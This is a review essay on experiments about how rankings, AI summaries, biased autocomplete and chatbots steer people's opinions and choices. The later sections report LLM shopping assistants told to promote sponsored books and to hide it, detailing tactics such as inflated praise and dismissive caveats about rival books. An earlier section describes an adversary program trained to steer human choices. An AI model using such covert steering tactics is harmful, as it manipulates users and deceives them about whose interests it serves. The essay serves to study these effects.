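Language models are useful for testing cues because they can present the same arguments in different ways. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read an assessment by experts, who recommended setting money aside for risks, and decided whether to approve it. They then questioned an assistant built on the language model GPT-5.4. The assistant always argued against the experts with the same counterarguments, which the researchers had written in advance.

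The warm version of the assistant opened by greeting the participant and praising the question, and it used emojis. The neutral version did none of these things. In each group, about half the participants also received explanations that referred to their own work, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant without personal references was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only personal references reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An assistant with both cues was nearly as persuasive as one with neither. But these differences hardly affected what people decided. Among those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had used.

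Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have signalled an intent to persuade. If so, a social cue made people more cautious, much as Crook expects. Another explanation they offer is that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the effect itself is uncertain because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects somewhat larger than those observed. The separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, although both changed along with the cues.

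Warmth also differs from agency. Every participant talked with an assistant that replied in full sentences, and participants rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm, at about 4.5 out of 7. The experiment therefore compares a conversational system with a friendlier one. It doesn't compare either with a plain list of the same counterarguments without a speaker, which is the comparison that matters most for systems without agent-like cues.

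First-person speech would be a more relevant cue to vary, because it distinguishes a text assistant from a list of facts. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment on a search engine that used a language model, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced trust and agreement with the answers. But a phrase such as "I'm not sure" expresses doubt as well as implying a speaker. To isolate the effect of the speaker, a researcher could compare "I recommend the second pair" with "Recommended: the second pair".

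### Resisting open advice and noticing hidden steering

Reactance begins when someone notices pressure. A person who reads that she should wash her clothes at a lower temperature knows that she is getting advice and what it is for. The viewer at ten o'clock sees only a cooking video. If she hasn't noticed that the order of the clips is keeping her up, she can't get angry about it, and a face on the screen doesn't change that. An experiment in which people find a robot's advice more irritating than written advice therefore cannot show that a visible agent would help them notice hidden influence.

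Crook expects people who recognise an agent to think about how it could undermine their goals. This caution is also more deliberate than reactance, which may involve no such thought and can make people reject advice that would have helped them. To observe this caution, researchers would have to see whether people check a claim, look further down a list or stop when they had planned to. The reliance test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this, and in that test the machine description was the one that helped.

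Most of the experiments also gave participants little reason to resist. Many of them already wanted to save energy and eat vegetables, and choices about the invented city did not affect their own lives. A single session with a robot is also a poor guide to how people respond to a system they use every night, because they may get used to a robot's face within a few days.

Adding a cue also doesn't guarantee that people recognise an agent. Inie et al. (2024) distinguish anthropomorphization, putting human features into a product or its description, from anthropomorphism, which happens in the person who perceives it. If a face fails to make people more careful, this would count against condition four only if they recognised an agent and trusted it, not if they ignored the face.

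The experiments give some support to the claim that people can resent open pressure more when it seems to come from somebody. They give little reason to think this resentment would protect users of a feed, and the compliance studies suggest that a friendly cue might make users easier to steer. A cue that made the feed's purpose visible, such as a character that openly competes for the viewer's time, might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

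Even a cue that makes people suspicious may not help them to detect steering. Suppose that 100 people see a list that favours the seller's own products and another 100 see a neutral list. Without a face beside the list, 20 people in the first group and 10 in the second suspect that someone has arranged it to influence them. With a face, the numbers are 40 and 30. The face makes both groups more suspicious, but the difference between them is still 10, so people are no better at telling the lists apart. General suspicion could still help a viewer to stop watching and go to bed earlier, but it could also lead her to reject recommendations she would have been glad to follow.

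## Laboratory experiments with rankings, recommendations and defaults

Ranked lists have almost no agent-like cues, so they are a good place to look for influence that meets little resistance. Researchers have reordered search results, attached false ratings to television programmes and trained software to steer people in simple games. Their experiments provide good evidence that such systems can change choices, but weaker evidence about whether people notice. Few of the experiments varied agent-like cues.

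### The search engine manipulation effect

In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on whether a biased search engine could change how undecided people would vote. They called the result the search engine manipulation effect, and Epstein (2023) later attached their article to his US Senate testimony. The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. To make sure they were undecided, Epstein and Robertson asked them about a foreign election, Australia's 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott.

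Participants read short biographies of both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates with a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages. The results and the web pages they linked to were the same for everyone, and only the order differed. One group saw pro-Gillard results first, another saw pro-Abbott results first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, participants said again how they would vote.

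In the two biased groups combined, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 48.4%. In the second experiment, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by moving a result for the other candidate into fourth place on the first page, and the number rose by 63.3%. In the third, they put such a result in third place, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how they would vote.

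Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them. They counted people as aware of the bias only if they said yes and mentioned bias in their comments. By this measure, 75% of people in the biased groups were unaware in the first experiment and 85% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers avoided asking directly about bias because a leading question can make people claim to have noticed something they missed. But someone may notice that a list is slanted without being bothered by it, so the true share of unaware people could be lower.

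Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. In a later experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, 8.6% recognised the bias, and their preferences shifted further on average than everyone else's, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication by Epstein's group. The article suggests that people may trust computer output too much. The people who noticed may also simply have read more of the results. The experiment did not randomly assign participants to notice the bias, so the comparison cannot show whether noticing itself made a difference. Explicit alerts, which researchers can assign at random, do seem to weaken the bias's influence.

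### What the percentages mean

Epstein and Robertson measured what they called vote manipulation power. If x people in the biased groups support the favoured candidate before the search and x′ support the candidate afterwards,

vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x

Suppose that 40 of 100 people support a candidate at first and 52 do so after using a biased search engine. The measure is 12/40, or 30%, although support grew by only 12 percentage points. If the candidate had started with 20 supporters and gained the same 12, the measure would be 60%.

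In the first San Diego experiment, about 68 people saw a biased ranking. If half of them supported the favoured candidate at the start, a rise of 48.4% means the candidate gained about 16 people, or 24% of the group. This is a large effect for ten minutes of reading, but the percentage is easy to misread. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein has spoken of shifting "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups". If a group is evenly divided at first, a rise of 80% takes the candidate from 50 supporters in 100 to 90, a gain of 40 people rather than 80.

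Epstein and Robertson defend the measure as the number someone rigging an election would want to know. That is debatable, because the result of an election depends on how many votes move. In the example with 12 people, suppose a tenth of all voters are undecided and they all use the biased search engine. The favoured candidate gains 1.2% of the total vote and the rival loses as much, so the margin changes by 2.4 percentage points, which would decide a close election but few others.

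### Whether people follow the order or what they read

In the first San Diego experiment, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate. Someone who read only that page may have come to prefer that candidate because she read only one side, which psychologists call an exposure effect. In an order effect, by contrast, people give more weight to what comes first even when they read both sides equally.

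In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of the order of search results. They recruited 364 people with mild opinions on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw ten search results, five on each side, and had to explore them for at least two minutes. The orders ranged from most biased, with all five results on one side first, to least biased, with the two sides mixed. About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale. But the average size of the change did not differ detectably between the orders, and the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it did.

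The main test measured how far people's opinions moved but ignored the direction, so this result is weaker evidence against the search engine manipulation effect than it looks. For example, if half the readers of a mixed list move up one point and the other half move down one point, the average size of the change is 1. It is also 1 if everyone who reads a biased list moves up one point. The test would find no difference between the two lists, although the biased list had changed more opinions in the direction it favoured.

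In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Draws and colleagues also compared how opinions changed depending on which side came first. With the most biased order, opinions rose by 0.50 points on average when supporting results came first and fell by 0.17 when opposing results did. When supporting results came first, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive, compared with 32% when opposing results came first. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from both sides, the order had no detectable effect on opinions. That group is small, but the pattern suggests that a ranking changes opinions mainly by changing what people read.

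Other experiments fit this explanation. Draws and colleagues cite studies on vaccination and medical treatment in which people adopted the view that a biased ranking favoured. In each of the earlier studies they discuss, most of the first-page results supported one view. The effect also seems to depend on people being undecided. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Some saw results that favoured the opposite view, but the study found no evidence of a systematic change in opinion.

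### Clicks and purchases

People click most on the first item in a list. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which the first search result received 32.5% of them and the second 17.6%. The effect of position is smaller than these figures suggest, because search engines try to put the most relevant results first, and people might have clicked on many of those results anyway.

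Showing results in random order avoids this problem. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Ursu analysed hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors the hotels in random order. She kept about 4.5 million of 9.9 million records after removing errors such as implausible prices. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked.

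The position can still change what people buy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 visitors click on a hotel when it comes first and 40 click when it comes tenth, and that 5% of those who click make a booking either way. The hotel gets five bookings in first place and two in tenth. The higher position leads more people to look at the hotel without making it seem more attractive to them. The INFORMS press release *Do we really buy those 'Top-Rated' deals when we shop online?* (2018) therefore answers both "yes" and "no" to whether rankings sell products. It adds that rankings save shoppers the effort of searching, even when they choose something further down the list.

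Clicks and purchases can move in opposite directions. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combined data from about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with experiments on a hotel search engine. When users could adjust a personalised ranking, they clicked more but were less likely to buy. Position may hardly matter when people compare only a few products, as in a 2026 book-shopping experiment where placement alone had almost no effect on choices.

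Ranking affects choices more directly in a video feed than on a hotel booking site. Expedia's visitors could read about a hotel, reject it and look at another before spending any money. With autoplay, the top-ranked clip starts before the viewer has considered it, so when its position draws her attention, it also affects how she spends her time.

### Ratings as anchors

A recommender can also affect how much people like something they have already seen. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested this in three laboratory experiments. In the first two, participants saw a rating that the system supposedly predicted they would give a television programme, then watched the programme and rated it themselves. The researchers had set some predictions artificially high or low, and participants' ratings moved towards them.

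Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to doubt the system's reliability, so it depended partly on trust. In the third experiment, larger distortions in the predicted rating had larger effects.

It is less clear whether the prediction changed how much participants enjoyed the programme or only how they rated it. A participant who enjoyed it moderately might give it three stars or four, and the prediction may only have helped her choose a number. To show that she enjoyed it more, the researchers would need other evidence, such as whether she later watched another episode. But even if only the ratings changed, they could mislead a recommender that trains on them. If the system predicts four stars for a programme she would otherwise have given three, and she then gives it four, its error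 will look like an accurate prediction.

Recommendations also seem to affect choices between people. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) told participants that an algorithm had analysed their personality, although the analysis was fake. Participants then saw photographs of invented political candidates or possible dates. In two of the four experiments, the algorithm openly recommended some people as highly compatible. In the other two, it recommended nobody but showed some photographs more often to make those faces more familiar.

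The open recommendation influenced choices of political candidates but not of dates, while the hidden repetition influenced choices of dates but not of political candidates. Perhaps people accept that an algorithm can match their opinions to a politician's, but prefer to judge for themselves whom they find attractive. If so, they resisted dating advice when they could see it and were influenced when they couldn't, which is close to what Crook would expect. However, repetition is a different kind of influence, not a hidden recommendation. A general tendency to resist visible influence should also have produced the same pattern for politics, but there the pattern was reversed. And participants knew only what the candidates looked like, so they had little reason to prefer anyone to begin with.

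### An adversary trained on a model of people

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance how to bias the list or the rating. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead used a program that learned how to steer people.

In their first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward of one cent. Before each choice, the program secretly decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 rounds, so it could not simply make the target pay more often. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

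1. They trained a small neural network on the records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network learned to predict a player's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to play against this model of a person. It earned a point whenever the model chose the target. Training on people directly would have taken far too long, because the adversary needed hundreds of thousands of training steps.
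3. They let the adversary assign rewards to 157 new participants. After each choice, the neural network updated its picture of the player, and the adversary used this to decide where to put the next rewards.

The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the model, so most of its effect carried over to people.

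The adversary succeeded by controlling which rewards people saw. It gave the target several rewards early on to start a habit, and then only occasional ones to maintain it. It mostly assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose that square. For example, some players tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

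These tactics depended on a good model of people. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their simulated feed. This adversary steered a Q-learning program to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the model of human players there only 58.1% of the time.

In the second task, participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and do nothing when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each person responded. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert.

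The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and decided how many to hand over. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible made generous repayments at first to gain people's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that made random repayments. The researchers used the same method to train another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and the gap between them shrank. The method can therefore also steer people towards a goal they might endorse.

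The first two tasks are the clearest examples of goal-directed steering without agent-like cues. The adversary had an explicit objective and learned how to achieve it from a model of human behaviour. In the first task, it also adapted to each person. It gave no advice or arguments, and participants saw only shapes and a symbol showing the result. On Crook's dimensions, it would score high on goal-directedness and learning, and very low on embodiment. The trust game is a less clear example because people may expect such a game to involve another player.

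Unlike the programs in simulations of recommenders, this adversary trained on a model of real behaviour and then had to influence real people.

However, participants had no reason to care which square they chose. Someone with a goal to protect, such as getting enough sleep, might have behaved less predictably. The experiment also had no version with a visible opponent, so it can't show that people were easy to steer because they saw no agent. It would be fairly simple to test this by having the same adversary assign the same rewards while half the participants watched an animated figure hide the rewards under the squares. If Crook is right, those participants should choose the target less often.

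### How large the average nudge is

Defaults, such as preselected express delivery, also influence choices without a speaker. Researchers usually study defaults together with other nudges, such as reminders and simplified forms, and disagree about how well nudges work on average.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined results from more than 200 publications with over two million participants. On average, nudges raised outcomes by 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person with a nudge scores higher than about 67% of people without one. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, as defaults do, worked better than nudges that provided information or reminders.

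But journals are more likely to publish successful experiments. Suppose five small trials of the same nudge change people's choices by −4, 0, 2, 4 and 8 percentage points. The average effect is 2 points, but if only the two most successful trials are published, the published average is 6. In their reply to Mertens and colleagues, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the data for this bias and reported an average d of 0.04. With an effect of that size, the average person with a nudge scores higher than only about 52% of people without one.

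Such a correction requires assumptions about which results are missing. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids most of this guesswork by using all the trials, published or not, run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. In these 126 trials, with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In a comparable set of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse.

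The government trials make a small positive average effect more plausible than an average of either 0.43 or zero. They are a poor guide to autoplay, though, because the units mostly tested letters, emails and other messages and seldom changed a default. Maier and colleagues also found signs that effects vary between nudges, so some may work well even if the typical one does very little.

A small average effect can still matter on a large platform. If a new default changes the choices of 1.4% of 100 million users, it affects 1.4 million people. A company can also test many versions and keep the ones that work, while a government agency usually sends only one or two versions of a letter.

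The dispute is also a reason to be cautious about experiments on rankings. The San Diego experiments had about 34 people in each group, and studies that small overestimate an effect if only the successful ones are reported. Epstein's group has replicated its findings several times with larger samples, but independent tests with different designs have produced more mixed results.

### AI-written summaries above search results

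Search engines now often answer a question before they list any pages. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. A summary can steer a reader by coming first and by leaving out information.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,004 American adults. Participants looked at a mock search results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle. A language model, instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms, had written it from the results.

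People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, whichever side it took. Summaries about harms also changed people's intentions and support for policies by about a third of a point. Summaries about benefits had no statistically detectable effect on either. A summary at the top changed attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but its position did not affect intentions or support for policies. This resembles the findings on rankings, where the order seemed to matter less than the balance of what people read.

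The summary repeated one side's points in a convenient form but added no information to the page, so new information cannot explain the effect. Xu and colleagues did not test the same paragraph without the AI label or with a human author, so their experiment does not show that people were less guarded because a machine had written it. Research on older search features suggests that the effect does not require AI authorship. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, studied the highlighted extracts that search engines display above their results. People tended to adopt whatever view the extract expressed and used its reasoning to explain their own opinion.

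In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested both written and spoken answers in three experiments with 1,736 Americans, again on an Australian election. Biased answer boxes above the search results raised support for the favoured candidate by up to 38.6%, measured as in the San Diego experiments. A single biased answer from a simulated voice assistant raised it by more than 40%. If people were much more guarded with a system that has a voice, the spoken answer should have had less effect. But the two kinds of answer were tested in separate experiments and differed in more than the voice, so this is only weak evidence against Crook's claim.

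Tone may matter too. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The AI gave information biased for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The bias strongly affected opinions, and the flattery had a smaller effect. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, however, a warm tone on its own seemed to make the assistant less persuasive. The studies also produced conflicting results on trust. People who trusted AI more were less affected by biased information about ranked-choice voting, but Xu and colleagues found that summaries often had more effect on people who trusted AI more.

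AI-written text can bias readers without anyone intending it. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which AI-written summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions. The summaries were factually accurate and answered neutral questions, but a summary can also influence people through its choice of facts and wording.

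Xu and colleagues used a static page on which participants could not click. This is more realistic than it sounds. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Searches that produce an overview may involve simpler questions, so this does not prove that overviews reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen tested that in a field experiment with 1,065 people using Google on their own computers, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). Ordinary search results received 39.8% fewer clicks when an overview appeared, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If rankings influence opinions mainly through what people read, a summary that replaces other reading could have more influence than the top result on an ordinary list.

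A summary could also lead people to a wider range of sources. In late 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers to see either ordinary search results or results below an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. The experiment measured what people read but didn't test whether their beliefs changed.

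### What artificial tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. American volunteers would not be governed by an Australian prime minister, and people who looked at photographs of fictitious potential dates would never meet them. Such tasks are suitable for testing whether any influence is possible, because participants have few opinions that could counteract it. But Crook's argument is about people with goals of their own to protect, and these tasks involved few such goals.

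The experiments were also short. Participants in Xu's study finished in about four and a half minutes and gave their opinions straight after seeing the page. A shift of 0.4 points could fade by the next day, or grow if people see similar summaries every day. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) is a little closer to ordinary searching, with three queries in a row and a question about attitudes after each. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from Epstein's group, reports that the effects of repeated biased content add up in simulations of Google, X and the voice assistant Alexa. Outside the laboratory, though, voters also hear from the other campaign, their families and the news between searches.

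Artificial tasks can understate the effect of a ranking as well as exaggerate it. Draws and colleagues made participants spend at least two minutes on ten results, and participants opened even the lowest-ranked ones about 15% of the time, compared with about 3% for the tenth result in earlier studies of ordinary searching. Someone searching at home is therefore more likely to read only the first few results, and to read only one side if those results all favour it.

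## Experiments with text assistants: suggested sentences and product advice

A ranking changes opinions mainly by changing what people read. A text assistant can also suggest words to someone who is writing, or argue for one product over another. Researchers have tested both uses, and often asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any influence.

### Suggested sentences that take a side

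*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of suggested wording. In it, 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. Some wrote unaided. The others had suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which favoured either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad.

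The assistant worked like autocomplete in an email program. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, grey text appeared after her last word. She could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another suggestion or keep typing. The researchers biased the suggestions by inserting a hidden instruction before her text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. The instruction failed when a writer argued firmly for the other side, because the model continued her argument. The researchers repeated the instruction just before her latest sentence, which brought the suggestions back to the intended view.

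Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people who used the biased assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also significantly more likely to say in a survey that they held the same opinion. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main survey question straight after the writing task, so that participants would be less inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But they deliberately made the bias strong, and they chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

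*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on more divisive topics, reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the work when it appeared in a journal in March 2026. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased.

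Biased AI writing suggestions shifted opinions even when writers were told about the bias, before or after they wrote, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people persuade themselves when they write a view down, which would help explain why warning them afterwards did not work.

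Crook could also explain the difference by saying that people may be less guarded with a suggestion, because it looks like help with their own sentence, while a finished argument looks like somebody's attempt to persuade them. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because people who accept suggestions both write the view themselves and see no obvious persuader. The suggestions in the 2023 experiment also had some agent-like cues. Jakesch and colleagues made the grey text appear letter by letter, with irregular delays, to resemble writing with a partner.

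### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own argument

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how suggestions change writers' opinions. They asked 19 people to write with a biased assistant of the same kind and interviewed them immediately afterwards, replaying the session on screen. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

The researchers describe three steps, based on the interviews. First, a writer pauses to think, and a complete sentence appears where she is about to type. It is hard not to read, and she begins to ask herself whether she agrees with it instead of what she thinks about social media. Next, she decides whether to keep it. Checking a sentence takes less effort than composing one, so she tends to accept it if it is well written and nothing in it seems wrong. Finally, she changes a few words or adds an example from her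 own life, which makes the sentence sound like her even though the idea came from the assistant.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting sentences about fake news, harassment and mental health problems, and the participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong". Another participant read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust them, and began pressing tab to accept suggestions before reading to the end.

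Participants nevertheless felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything. One said they had not been influenced, since they had turned some suggestions down. That is a sensible test for a single sentence, but the assistant also affected which arguments came up, so a writer who judges each sentence on its merits can still end up with a one-sided essay.

Some people did notice. One participant thought the suggestions had an agenda, found them annoying and argued against them, though the suggestions still determined the topic of the argument.

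The logs from the larger experiment fit this account. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the positive one wrote more about connections around the world. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so this difference is good evidence that the assistants influenced what people wrote.

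Bhat and colleagues also estimate that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer covered it by 3.97. If 10% of people would otherwise mention addiction, about 31% would do so after seeing a suggestion about it. For text that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between groups because the model continues what a writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction is more likely to see a suggestion about it.

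### Advertisements inside answers

A writing assistant's bias may be unintended, but companies have an obvious motive to bias shopping advice, since sellers will pay for recommendations. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, showed that this is technically easy by building a system on top of ChatGPT that works advertisements into its answers when they suit the topic. The system can also look up product information, so it can promote brands absent from the language model's training data. In one example, someone asks for general travel ideas and receives a detailed, personalised itinerary for Japan because the advertiser is a company called "Travel Japan".

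Companies have since begun to sell advertising around AI answers. Google introduced it in AI Overviews in October 2024. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) mentions both developments as background, along with an estimate that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures people's preferences about advertisements in AI answers, cites other research on how to auction and price them.

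None of this shows that a company instructs its assistant to argue for sponsors without telling users. An advertisement can appear in a labelled box beside an answer, as on a search page, without changing the answer. The experiments on shopping assistants mostly test the more worrying possibility that the assistant promotes products in the answer itself.

### Two products and two opposite steers

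*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which participants imagined buying one of two products. They first talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, which asked what they were looking for and subtly steered them towards one product. The researchers told the assistant not to lie, and varied which product it favoured.

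About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The researchers inferred this by comparing groups, since each participant saw the assistant favour only one of the products. Participants also rated a product as 19% more attractive when the assistant favoured it.

The 36% figure overstates how far the assistant moved people from the choice they would have made with neutral advice, because it adds together two effects in opposite directions. Suppose half of all customers would choose product A after a neutral conversation. If steering towards A raises this to 68% and steering towards B lowers it to 32%, reversing the direction changes 36% of choices, but each steer changes only 18%. The two effects need not be equal. If A was already close to the most customers it could attract, the same total could come from a gain of 6 points for A and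 a loss of 30. Measuring each effect separately would require a group that received neutral advice.

When asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 61% said yes and 39% did not notice. These figures are hard to interpret without a neutral group, since some people might suspect any shopping assistant of selling something. The steering worked better on people who hadn't noticed it, but it also significantly affected those who had.

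### Choosing a book with a search engine or a chatbot

Salvi and colleagues offered participants a real choice and had a way to measure what participants would have chosen without promotion. They let 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and each of them expected to receive the chosen book. Of the books it showed, the software secretly marked one in five as sponsored.

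It picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others and no closer to a reader's taste. Without any effective promotion, about 20% of participants should therefore choose a sponsored book. This baseline serves as the neutral comparison that Werner and colleagues lacked.

Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- In the search version, they typed queries and saw ten results per page, with two sponsored books at the top.
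- In the plain chat version, an assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- In the persuasive version, the researchers also told the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- In the labelled version, the assistant had the same aim, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and each promoted book had a "Sponsored" label.
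- In the concealed version, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Five language models served as the assistant: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The results did not differ significantly between them.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in people keeping their book after debriefing |
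|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Plain chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chat with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

With the search version, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The share with the plain chat version was slightly above chance, but not significantly higher than with search. Persuasion made a much larger difference. About 80% of people would otherwise have chosen a book without a sponsor, and the persuasive assistant changed the choice of roughly half of them, assuming that it discouraged nobody from choosing a sponsored book.

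Salvi and colleagues compared how the assistant described the sponsored book and the others in each conversation. The assistant almost always praised the sponsored book more, using superlatives or emotional language, and often linked it to what the reader had said she liked. Its descriptions of the sponsored book were 67 words longer on average. It also added caveats about the other books or described them too briefly to give a reason to read them. It rarely made outright false claims.

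The caveats and the flat descriptions were the tactics most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the assistant chose its own tactics and some readers may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade. If the link is causal, much of the steering came from what the assistant wrote about the unsponsored books, and a reader who checked only the praise for exaggeration would miss it.

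### How many readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who had then named the books they thought the assistant or search engine had favoured. The detection score combines the two answers. Someone who reports no bias scores zero, and everyone else scores the share of their named books that were really sponsored. The average score is therefore

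detection score = share who reported bias × average accuracy of the books they named

With the persuasive assistant, 22.3% of participants reported bias and 80.1% of their identifications were correct, giving a score of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). The score is low mainly because most participants noticed nothing. Those who suspected the assistant usually knew which books it was promoting.

In the search version, a score of 2.9% and an accuracy of 24.4% imply that about 12% of people reported bias. But they identified sponsored books only slightly better than by guessing, which would be right 20% of the time because one book in five was sponsored. So some people suspect promotion even when they cannot tell where it is, and some of the 22.3% with the persuasive assistant may not have noticed anything specific.

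Concealment cut the share who reported bias to 14.6% and the score to 9.5%. It also made the assistant less persuasive, because it wrote less about the sponsored books and treated the other books more fairly. These differences statistically account for 57% of the loss in persuasion.

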